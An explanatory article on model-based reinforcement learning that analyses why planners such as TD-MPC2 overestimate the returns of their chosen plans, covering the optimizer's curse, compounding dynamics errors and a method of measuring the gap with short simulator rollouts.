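# Measuring how far a learned model's planned returns exceed true returns, using short simulator rollouts

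## How does a planner arrive at the return it predicts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and can use these predictions to compare courses of action before committing to one. A search procedure called the planner makes this comparison. It scores many action sequences by the reward each should bring over time and selects the one with the highest score. That score is often higher than what the sequence actually earns. Measuring the excess requires knowing what goes into the score and which learned network supplies each part.

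### A walking robot and its return

One example is the walker, a two-legged robot from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a set of benchmark tasks that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. The walker is confined to a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each step the agent observes the state, the robot's situation at that moment, as 24 numbers, which *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) lists as body orientations, torso height and joint velocities. The action is a set of six joint torques, each between -1 and 1. In the walking task, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on torso height and forward velocity, as *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it. A walker striding upright at the target speed receives about 1 per step, and one lying on the floor receives close to 0.

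The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, with less weight on reward that comes later. The return from a state is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first action and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, the paper behind the agent of that name, use γ = 0.99 for the Control Suite. They also hold each action for two simulator steps, so that an episode of 1,000 steps comes to 500 decisions. At this discount a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a walker that earned 1 at every decision forever would have a return of 100.

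A return depends on how the robot behaves after the starting state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state onward.

### The learned parts

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, the first agent in the family that includes TD-MPC2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control in the mid-2020s. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned TD-MPC2 into BMPC, and *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) built on BMPC. All four agents have the same five learned parts.

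| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Observed state | Latent: an internal code for the state |
| Dynamics model | Latent and action | Predicted next latent |
| Reward model | Latent and action | Predicted reward for that action |
| Value head | Latent (in TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, also an action) | Predicted return from there on under the policy network |
| Policy network | Latent | A proposed action, without any search |

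For the walker, the standard TD-MPC2 encoder turns 24 observed numbers into a latent of 512 numbers. TD-MPC2 has no decoder to turn a latent back into an observation. Hansen, Wang and Su left it out deliberately, because predicting everything about a future scene is hard and most of it is irrelevant to reward. As a result, nobody can look at a predicted latent and see whether the robot is still standing. One can only feed the latent to the reward model and the value head, or compare it with the encoding of a state that the simulator reached.

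### The formula for the planned return

Write $z_t$ for the latent of the current state, $a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}$ for a sequence of H actions, f for the dynamics model, R for the reward model and V for the value head. The planned return is

$$\hat{Q}_H = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u R(\hat{z}_{t+u}, a_{t+u}) + \gamma^H V(\hat{z}_{t+H})$$

with $\hat{z}_t = z_t$ and $\hat{z}_{t+u+1} = f(\hat{z}_{t+u}, a_{t+u})$. The hats mark predictions. Only the starting latent comes from a real observation; the dynamics model produces every later one from the one before, so an error at the first step carries into the rest.

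The sum adds up the discounted predicted rewards for the H actions, where H is the horizon. In the term $\gamma^H V(\hat{z}_{t+H})$, the value head predicts the return remaining after the horizon from the last predicted latent, and $\gamma^H$ discounts that prediction back to the present. Using this prediction in place of all later rewards is called bootstrapping. If the value head also needs an action, the policy network can supply it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) writes the final term this way for its TD-MPC-style planner.

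TD-MPC2 and BMPC plan with H = 3, so for the walker the formula comes to

$$\hat{r}_0 + 0.99\,\hat{r}_1 + 0.98\,\hat{r}_2 + 0.97\,V(\hat{z}_3).$$

The walker that earns 1 at every decision has a return of 100, of which the three reward terms contribute 2.97 and the value head contributes 97.03. Doubling the horizon to six, as Evers and colleagues do when their agent acts, raises the rewards' contribution only to 5.85. Nearly all of the predicted return is therefore a single network's prediction. The value head's influence on the choice between plans may be smaller than 97%, since all candidates start from the same state and have much of their value in common.

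The planner stops after three steps because, according to Hansen, Wang and Su, long searches take a lot of computation and an accurate model is hard to obtain. It still needs the value head, because a planner that counted only three rewards would not penalize a lunge that gains speed now and ends in a fall a second later.

Evers and colleagues compare the formula with the quantity it estimates, the plan's true return. The true return has the same form, but it uses the simulator's actual rewards, the state the simulator actually reaches after H actions, and the true value of following the policy network from that state. Errors in the dynamics model, the reward model or the value head can make the planned return differ from the true return.

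### One search

The formula scores a given action sequence. To find a sequence that scores well, the TD-MPC agents use model predictive path integral control (MPPI). For the walker, a three-step plan consists of 18 numbers, six torques per step, and MPPI keeps a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean and spread for each number.

With the settings of TD-MPC2, a round of the search begins with 512 candidate sequences. The planner draws most of them from the Gaussians and gets 24 by letting the policy network act inside the dynamics model. It computes the planned return of each, keeps the 64 best and discards the rest. Then it refits the Gaussians to those 64. If $\hat{Q}_i$ is the planned return of the i-th surviving sequence and $a_i$ its actions, the new mean and spread are

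$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (a_i - \mu)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}, \qquad w_i = e^{\tau \hat{Q}_i}.$$

The constant τ sets how much more weight the planner gives to sequences with higher planned returns. At the usual τ = 0.5, a sequence whose planned return is 2 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. A lower limit of 0.05 on the spread keeps the search from settling too early.

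The next round draws from the refitted Gaussians, which are closer to the plans that scored well. After six rounds the planner has computed 3,072 planned returns for a single decision, or about 1.5 million in an episode. It draws the plan from the final distribution, and the robot carries out only the first action. The planner then searches again from the new state, reusing the old means, shifted by one step, but widening the spreads to avoid getting stuck near the previous plan. Planning a few steps ahead, executing one and replanning is called model predictive control, the "MPC" in all these names.

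In principle, the plan is the action sequence with the highest planned return. A search by sampling only approximates it, and harder tasks have a much larger space to search. The Control Suite's dog, for example, has 38 action dimensions, so a three-step plan consists of 114 numbers. In such tasks, the planner runs two extra rounds of search.

MPPI originally rolled candidates forward with written equations of motion, not learned networks. Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) tested it this way on a simulated cart-pole, race car and quadrotor in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*. Their version takes a weighted average of all the samples; Hansen, Wang and Su adapted it to keep only the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which Hansen, Wang and Su credit to Rubinstein (1997), also samples sequences, keeps the best and refits the distribution,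 but its standard form weights the kept sequences equally.

### Learning from replayed experience

The agent alternates between collecting experience and training on it. As the robot acts, the agent stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million entries in TD-MPC2. Each training update samples 256 short sequences from the buffer, encodes the first state of each, and runs the dynamics model forward through the actions the robot took. The update then jointly reduces the distance between each predicted latent and the encoding of the state that actually followed, the error in the predicted reward, and the error in the predicted value.

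The reward model and the value head get much of this training on latents that the dynamics model has rolled forward. Evers and colleagues point out that these networks therefore learn to compensate for the dynamics model's mistakes. As a result, a value head may not work as well with a different dynamics model.

Rewards and following states are on record, so the agent can check its predictions of them directly. No such record exists for the value. TD-MPC2 instead trains the value head towards a target,

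$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(z', \pi(z')),$$

where r is the recorded reward, z′ the latent of the state that followed, π(z′) the action the policy network proposes there, and $\bar{Q}$ a slowly updated copy of the value head. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the names. The target contains one real reward and, for all the rest, the value head's own earlier opinion. BMPC goes a step further from the record. Its target starts from a stored state, but the policy network picks the action and the learned models predict both the reward and the next latent, so errors in any of them can enter the value head as well.

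TD-MPC2 trains its policy network to propose the action with the highest value-head estimate, with a small bonus for randomness, whereas BMPC trains its policy network to imitate the planner. Stored examples of the planner's output become outdated as the networks improve, so at every tenth update BMPC takes 20 of the samples and runs the planner again from their stored states. Replay states like these can serve as starting points for planning whether or not the robot is about to act.

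Several of these parts are ensembles, which are sets of networks that start from different random weights and are trained to make the same prediction. The agent averages or otherwise combines their outputs. TD-MPC2 has five value heads, and its training target uses the lower value from two heads picked at random. BMPC has only two heads, which *Dream-MPC* (2026) treats as BMPC's main architectural difference from TD-MPC2. Evers and colleagues add an ensemble of four dynamics models and average the planned return over it, hoping to reduce the effect of any one network's error.

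### The planner acts, but the value head describes the policy network

The target for the value head assumes that the policy network chooses the next action, but during an episode the planner chooses it. The target uses the policy network because a target based on the planner would need a full search for every training sample. Hansen, Wang and Su knew that their policy network was worse than the planner on complex tasks, but judged it good enough for learning values.

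Wang and colleagues disagree. When they ran TD-MPC2's policy network without the planner, it nearly matched the planner at making the walker run but fell far behind on the humanoid and the dog. The value head therefore estimates returns for a weaker policy than the planner the agent acts with. They then trained a better policy network by imitation and tested two uses for it on the humanoid and dog running tasks. Letting it propose sequences to the planner brought no improvement, but learning the better policy's values improved performance. BMPC learns values this way throughout, and its policy network performs almost as well as its planner.

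A planned return is therefore a prediction of what the robot would earn by carrying out these three actions and then handing control to the policy network for good. The real agent replans at every decision and may well earn more. Comparing planned returns with episode scores would mix the prediction error with the benefit of replanning, which is why the true return of a plan also has the policy network take over after the horizon.

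Wang and colleagues also measured how much the search adds by subtracting the average planned return of the policy network's proposals from that of the chosen sequence. In the humanoid and dog tasks, the difference kept growing during training. They interpret it as the improvement from planning, and the planner's higher episode scores support this interpretation. But the same networks predict both returns, so a larger difference could come from either a better plan or a more overestimated return.

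Separating the two requires actually running the plan from the state in which the planner made it. This calls for a simulator, because a physical robot cannot be returned to the middle of a stride. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, in the engine's documentation, describes a state that consists mainly of positions, velocities, actuator activations and the time, along with functions that save this state and restore it so that the simulation can continue from there. The walker's 24 observations are not this state, so an experimenter must save the state alongside them or reconstruct it. MuJoCo is deterministic, so two copies with identical inputs take identical steps. Exact repetition also requires restoring the accelerations from the previous step, which the engine uses as a first guess when it solves for contact forces. Without them, tiny differences can arise and grow over a long run, though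 they should hardly matter over a few steps.

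## Why does the plan that scores best fall short of its score?

A planner can overestimate its plan's return even if the learned models are right on average. Suppose the errors in the planned returns average zero, with some action sequences scoring too high and others too low. The planner selects for high scores, and a sequence can score highly because it is good or because the models overestimate its return. Overrated sequences are therefore more common among the top scorers than among all sequences.

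### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $v_i$ for the true return of candidate i and $\hat v_i$ for its planned return. Let w be the candidate with the highest planned return and b the one with the highest true return. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

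The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true return than b, and the second because no candidate has a higher planned return than w. The prediction errors don't affect which candidate is b, so if they average zero, the right-hand side averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, must then average at least zero. The proof does not require the errors to be independent.

Suppose that every candidate plan for the walker has a true return of 60, where perfect walking is worth 100. Suppose also that each planned return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The highest of n scores then exceeds 60, on average, by 10 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Smith and Winkler give that maximum as 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It is about 2.3 for 64 draws and 3.0 for 512. On average, a planner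 will therefore predict a return of about 83 for the best of 64 candidates, which is 23 too high, and about 90 for the best of 512, which is 30 too high. Since every plan is worth 60, comparing more candidates only adds chances of a large error.

In a real search, unlike in this example, the candidates differ in true return, and a clearly better plan tends to score highest because of its true return rather than its error. With two candidates and the same errors as in the example, the winner's score is 5.6 too high on average if the true returns are equal, but only 2.1 too high if they are 20 apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original paper's three-candidate figures for this effect, which came from a faulty simulation, and confirms that the overestimate shrinks as the true returns move apart.

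The errors are also correlated, because all candidates start from the same state and pass through the same networks. An error they all share doesn't affect which one wins. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the excess from selection is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, and the 30 points for 512 candidates become just under 10. Shared errors still inflate the scores, though. If the value head is 15 too high everywhere near the current state, every planned return is about 15 too high, and selection adds its excess to that.

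MPPI draws a new plan from its final distribution instead of returning the best of its 512 candidates. If errors were independent from one sequence to the next, the new plan's error would average zero and the curse would disappear. But a neural network's errors tend to vary smoothly with its inputs, so similar sequences have similar errors. When the planner shifts its distribution towards an overrated region, the next 512 candidates come from that region too, and the planner can move towards the sequences that the models overrate most. The correlation that weakens selection within a round can therefore increase the overestimate over several rounds. The figures of 23 and 30 illustrate the mechanism, but they are not a prediction of a TD-MPC agent's shortfall.

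Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and pull it towards a prior estimate. If true returns vary with a standard deviation of 10 and so do the errors, each score should move halfway back to the average. This works when the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where one would get them. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it, but they assume a known cost function and independent samples of the uncertain quantity. For a planner with learned networks, nobody knows the size of the errors until someone compares predictions with outcomes.

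### Where the errors enter

Write $s_u$ for the state that the simulator reaches after u actions of the plan, $r_u$ for the reward it gives there, and $V^\pi$ for the true value of following the policy network. Counting steps from the start of the plan, the planned return exceeds the true return by

$$\sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u\big[R(\hat z_u,a_u)-r_u\big]\;+\;\gamma^H\big[V(\hat z_H)-V^\pi(s_H)\big].$$

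The first reward prediction uses the encoding of a real state, so any error in it comes only from the reward model. From the second step on, the reward model's input is a latent predicted by the dynamics model, so the reward predictions also include some of the dynamics model's error. The value head uses the last latent, where the state error has had the most steps to grow. It would make errors even with a perfect latent, for instance because the agent trained it on states that the planner visited but the policy network would not.

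How fast the state error grows depends on what each step does to the error already there. Suppose that each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After k steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

With ε = 0.1 and L = 1.2, this comes to 0.36 after three steps and 118 after thirty. With L = 0.9, the system damps its errors, and the limit is 0.27 after three steps and still below 1 after thirty. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, use a recursion of this form for models that predict the states of networks of agents and tools. They prove that the bound on the resulting planning loss grows faster than linearly with the horizon if the growth factor is above 1/γ. In their tests on seven kinds of graph, however, the median error hardly changed between 4 and 32 steps, though some runs on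 three of the seven diverged. Errors can compound in any rollout, but how strongly they do depends on the system.

### From state error to return error

The classic result on how a wrong model affects returns is the simulation lemma, which Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Kearns and Singh (1998). Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a known reward function. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts for it, then

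$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\big\|\hat P(\cdot|s,a)-P(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1\Big].$$

P is the true probability distribution over the next state, and P̂ is the model's prediction of it. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return.

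With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, $V_{\max}$ is 100. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is also about 100 decisions, so the factor in front of the average is 10,000. If the differences in probability add up to just 0.01 per step, the predicted return could be wrong by 100, the whole range of possible returns. The horizon enters twice because the model can make an error at any of about 100 decisions, and each error can change everything that follows it. Jiang describes the growth as linear in the horizon because he treats $V_{\max}$ as a separate quantity. If the reward per step has a fixed limit, $V_{\max}$ also grows with the horizon, and the bound is quadratic.

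For a fixed sequence of actions, the square is easier to see. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, bounds the error in the predicted return over T steps when the true environment is deterministic. Leave out discounting, let rewards lie between 0 and M, and let the model predict the wrong next state with probability ε at each step. The error due to the dynamics model is then at most

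$$2M\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\;=\;M\varepsilon\,T(T-1),$$

since a mistake after step t can spoil the T − t rewards still to come. Errors of the reward model itself come on top. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06 for three steps and 8.7 for thirty, so a tenfold longer rollout raises it 145-fold.

This count makes a three-step rollout look safe because it covers only the rewards within the rollout. The TD-MPC agents also pass the last predicted latent to a value head, which supplies up to 97 of the 100 points. Suppose the value head's output changes by 10 for each unit of distance between latents. The state error of 0.36 from the example above would then shift the planned return by 3.5, more than the three rewards together can contribute.

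Such bounds are upper limits, and actual errors can be much smaller. Jiang points out that they fit poorly with the usual way of training. The simulation lemma treats a deterministic network that predicts a single, slightly wrong next state as completely wrong, because the network gives the true next state no probability. Small errors are harmless only where the value is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Predicting a walker's torso a millimetre too high barely changes the value when the walker is steady, but when it is close to falling, the same error may determine whether the model predicts a stride or a tumble.

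A model can predict the wrong state and still predict the right reward. Talvitie gives the example of a simplified video game in which a spaceship shoots at targets and a hit in the middle earns 20 points. One of his models predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood and draws the moment of impact incorrectly, producing a picture that never appears in the real game. Recorded data therefore can't show what reward the reward model should assign to this picture, but a prediction of 20 points would be good enough for planning. For this reason, he proves a tighter bound that compares the rewards in the model's rollout with those in the real one, regardless of whether the states match. The TD-MPC agents get a similar benefit from training their reward models and value heads on predicted latents.

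The simulation lemma concerns a single policy that somebody has already chosen. Arumugam and colleagues give a version that covers every policy in a set Π at once, for a model estimated from n samples of each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the set has a value error above

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}},$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The squared horizon is in front, and |Π| appears under the root, so the guarantee weakens as the planner has more policies to choose from. This is the optimizer's curse again, now combined with compounding error. In small random environments, Arumugam and colleagues found that agents often did better in reality when they planned with a lower discount factor than the one that would judge them. They call the problem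 planner overfitting, and the best discount factor rose as the model had more data to learn from.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

Long rollouts do not always drift far from the true trajectory. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) trained dynamics models on 20,000 random steps of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. When they rolled the models forward with fixed action sequences, the predictions drifted from the true trajectories, sooner for poor models than for good ones, and no model stayed close for hundreds of steps. But all models except the worst stayed close when a policy chose each action from the state that the model had just predicted.

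The difference comes from feedback. If the model wrongly predicts that the pole leans to the left, the policy pushes the cart to correct the lean, and the predicted trajectory returns to upright, where the real one is too. In the recursion above, the policy lowers L. A fixed sequence applies the same pushes whatever the predicted state, so it doesn't correct the gap between the two trajectories.

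Over 1,000 steps, the rollouts with a reacting policy predicted returns with a typical error of 3.9. A network that learned returns by bootstrapping from its own estimates, much as a value head does, had a typical error of 26.1. A network with the same layout had an error of only 6.4 after training on the rollouts' results, so the network's size did not cause the larger error. Balancing a pole is a favourable case because a good policy keeps returning to the same few states. A policy may help less with a running robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

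A TD-MPC agent's plan can't react to what happens during its H steps, because the planner scores a fixed sequence of actions. Replanning lets the real robot react, but only after the planner has made its prediction. After the horizon, the policy network would react if it were rolled forward, but the planner uses the value head's estimate instead.

### Longer searches and worse plans

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of how a search finds a model's errors. They compare planning to an adversarial attack, in which somebody adjusts a trained network's input until it gives the output they want. A planner adjusts actions until the model predicts a high return, and the better the planner optimizes, the more easily it finds errors to exploit.

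Their first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on about half a million steps of normal operation and gave a planner the goal of raising production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly. In the simulator, the reactor departed from the predicted course and exceeded its pressure limit.

They then plotted predicted and true rewards for plans on two standard MuJoCo tasks, using models trained for five episodes. The two curves agreed on cart-pole, which has one action dimension, but diverged on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six. The mismatch was larger when the planner followed the model's gradients with Adam, a standard optimizer, than when it sampled with CEM.

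As a remedy, Boney and colleagues trained a second network to remove noise from past trajectories and penalized plans that this network altered heavily, since such plans are unlike the training data. With three models trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised CEM's average return on the half-cheetah from 10,955 to 12,967. The spread was around 3,000 both times, so the gain is less certain than the averages suggest. Planning with Adam instead of CEM failed completely without the penalty. The penalty also discouraged exploration, and agents that trained with it from the start learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

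Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the problem far more systematically. They tested released world models, which consist of an encoder and a dynamics model, on tasks with a goal image. The planner's score is a cost, the distance between the last predicted latent and the encoding of the goal, so lower is better. There is no reward model or value head, so any gap between predicted and true cost must come from the predicted states.

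In the basic set-up, CEM runs for 30 iterations. In each one, it scores 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. A plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent per block. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting state. This shows whether more search improves the plan's result in the simulator or only its predicted score.

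On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the share of 148 problems solved by the plan rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and, in a longer search, to 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after iteration 11. Success also fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

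These averages don't show how many good plans the search discarded. Tian and colleagues therefore counted the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved but the final plan did not. They did this for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner.

| Task | Planner and world model | Problems lost, out of those once solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI on DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
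| Wall | CEM on DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Wall | MPPI on JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | CEM on JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | CEM on LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI on LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM on LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| PushT | CEM on LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| PushT | CEM on JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM on DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| TwoRoom | CEM on LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
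| TwoRoom | MPPI on LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PointMaze | CEM on DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had once solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three world models, so the losses are not due to a single search method or network. On PointMaze, however, CEM solved all 50 problems and lost none.

In another experiment, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration of the search on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost, and the rest was model error. By iteration 20, only 44% did. Early in the search, the candidates differ a lot, so ranking them by score mostly picks out better ones. As the distribution narrows, the true differences shrink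 and model error affects the ranking more.

Wall is an extreme case with a known cause. In its training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned a mixture of both and predicts that an action moves the agent only half as far as it does. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM lost only 5% of its solved problems and its final success rose to 0.82. Before fine-tuning, the model's validation error was normal, so the usual check during training did not reveal the problem.

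Limiting the actions to the range of the training data is only a partial fix. On Wall, it lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans there combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts. Tripling the number of candidates brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

Tian and colleagues' own fix uses a small network to estimate the sum of the five actions between two consecutive predicted latents. The planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match this estimate. This raised CEM's final success from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, without retraining the world model.

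Replanning hides much of the damage. On Wall, the released evaluation stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. With a second plan, CEM reached 0.88. TD-MPC2 replans after every step and searches for only six rounds over three actions, so it has less opportunity to exploit its model in a single search. It also keeps training on the results of its actions, whereas these world models stayed fixed. The results on Wall therefore don't show how far TD-MPC2's planned returns exceed its true returns.

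### Why the check has to come from outside

Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores, including the model's predicted cost, can be used to identify bad plans. They used problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned into a failure, and measured how well each score separated the two groups on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted latent to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and scores based on the size of the actions reached at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

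The results are poor because the search has already selected plans whose predicted endings look like the goal, so even a failing plan has a realistic predicted ending. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be, and on Wall all but one did. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one for the same problem, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. Their repair also relies on the model's predictions, but it only has to change how candidates rank during the search, and it does not estimate how far a given plan will fall short.

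Even a second model, fitted separately, can miss the overestimate, because it can make the same mistake as the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses "winner's curse" for the optimism that results from optimizing a decision with a model fitted to past data. In one of its examples, an outcome rises steadily with a dose up to a threshold, then falls, reaching zero at the maximum dose of 1. If the threshold is 0.9, a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data on random doses, is accurate almost everywhere but keeps rising to the end. The optimizer therefore picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts 95% of the best possible outcome and the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to fresh data would be the same line, so it would give the same wrong prediction.

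Splitting the data removes errors that come from chance in one sample, but not errors that both models make because they have the same form or have little data in the same region. Bastani and colleagues prove that scarce data can cause shared errors even when the model family contains the truth, because the usual safeguards against overfitting bias the predictions where data are scarce. Two dynamics models with the same architecture and replay buffer could easily share such errors.

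A simulation of assigning refugees to 43 locations shows how large the effect could be in practice. The data were arranged so that no assignment could beat a random one in expected employment, yet evaluating the assignments with the fitted model showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment that used such evaluations had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 evaluated their decisions with a fitted model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the decisions.

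Their preferred alternative uses real outcomes from past cases in which somebody made the decision that the optimizer recommends. This is unbiased but noisy, because few past cases match. An experimenter with a simulator doesn't need a matching case and can run the planner's actions from the state in which it chose them.

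## How can a short rollout in the simulator expose the shortfall?

An experimenter could measure a plan's true return by running the planned actions in the simulator, letting the policy network continue for hundreds of steps, and adding up all the real rewards. A short rollout takes less computation because it stops after the H planned actions and uses a value head to estimate the rest, as the planner does. Since the planner's score and the new score are calculated the same way after the horizon, any difference between them comes from what the learned models predicted for those H steps.

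### Three scores for one plan

Take a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ made in state $s_0$. As before, $s_u$ is the state that the simulator reaches after u actions, $r_u$ is the real reward, and hats mark predictions. Write $z_H$ for the encoding of the real end state $s_H$, and $\hat z_H$ for the latent that the dynamics model predicted in its place. The planned return, the simulator reference and the true return are then

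$$G_{\text{plan}} = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u R(\hat z_u,a_u) + \gamma^H V(\hat z_H)$$

$$G_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u r_u + \gamma^H V(z_H)$$

$$G_{\text{true}} = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u r_u + \gamma^H V^\pi(s_H).$$

The simulator reference and the true return contain the same rewards and the same end state. They differ only in how they value that state, so

$$\underbrace{G_{\text{plan}}-G_{\text{true}}}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{G_{\text{plan}}-G_{\text{sim}}}_{\text{measured gap}} + \gamma^H\big[V(z_H)-V^\pi(s_H)\big].$$

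The bracketed term is the value head's error at the state the robot actually reaches, and a short rollout provides no information about it. Evers and colleagues use the simulator reference as a proxy for the true return, which assumes this error is small.

The measured gap splits again:

$$G_{\text{plan}}-G_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u\big[R(\hat z_u,a_u)-r_u\big] + \gamma^H\big[V(\hat z_H)-V(z_H)\big].$$

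The sum is the reward error. The other term is the change in predicted value from ending in a different state than the model predicted. The same value head computes both values in this term, each from its own latent. The term is zero if the dynamics model predicts the end state perfectly or if its mistakes don't change the value head's output. The comparison is fair for the agent of Evers and colleagues because they train the value heads both on latents straight from the encoder and on latents that the dynamics model has rolled forward.

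One can divide the reward error in the same way by giving the reward model the encodings of the real states. The error that remains comes from the reward model itself, and the error that disappears comes from predicting the wrong states. Song and Cai bound these two contributions for a fixed action sequence. Without discounting or amplification of errors, the contribution from wrong states can grow with the square of the horizon, as in Talvitie's bound, while the reward model's contribution grows only linearly with the horizon.

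These splits are exact, but their terms can have either sign, so they can cancel. If the model predicts the rewards 5 points too high and the end value 5 points too low, the measured gap is zero. Each term is therefore worth recording along with the sum.

### A worked example

Suppose the walker's planner looks three steps ahead with γ = 0.99. It predicts a reward of 1 at each step and an end value of 60. In the simulator, the same actions earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The value head gives the end state reached there a value of 52, but following the policy network from that state would earn 45.

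| | Planned return | Simulator reference | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Discounted sum of rewards | 2.970 | 1.985 | 1.985 |
| End value | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| End value times 0.99³ | 58.218 | 50.456 | 43.663 |
| Score | 61.188 | 52.441 | 45.648 |

The measured gap is about 8.7 and the total gap about 15.5. Reward error accounts for 0.99 points of the measured gap and the change in predicted value for 7.76. The falling rewards suggest that the robot is losing its balance, and most of the resulting loss of reward comes after the third step, where only the value head can account for it. The value head's estimate drops from 60 to 52, which reflects part of the loss but is still 7 points too high. After discounting, those 7 points are the 6.79 that the short rollout misses.

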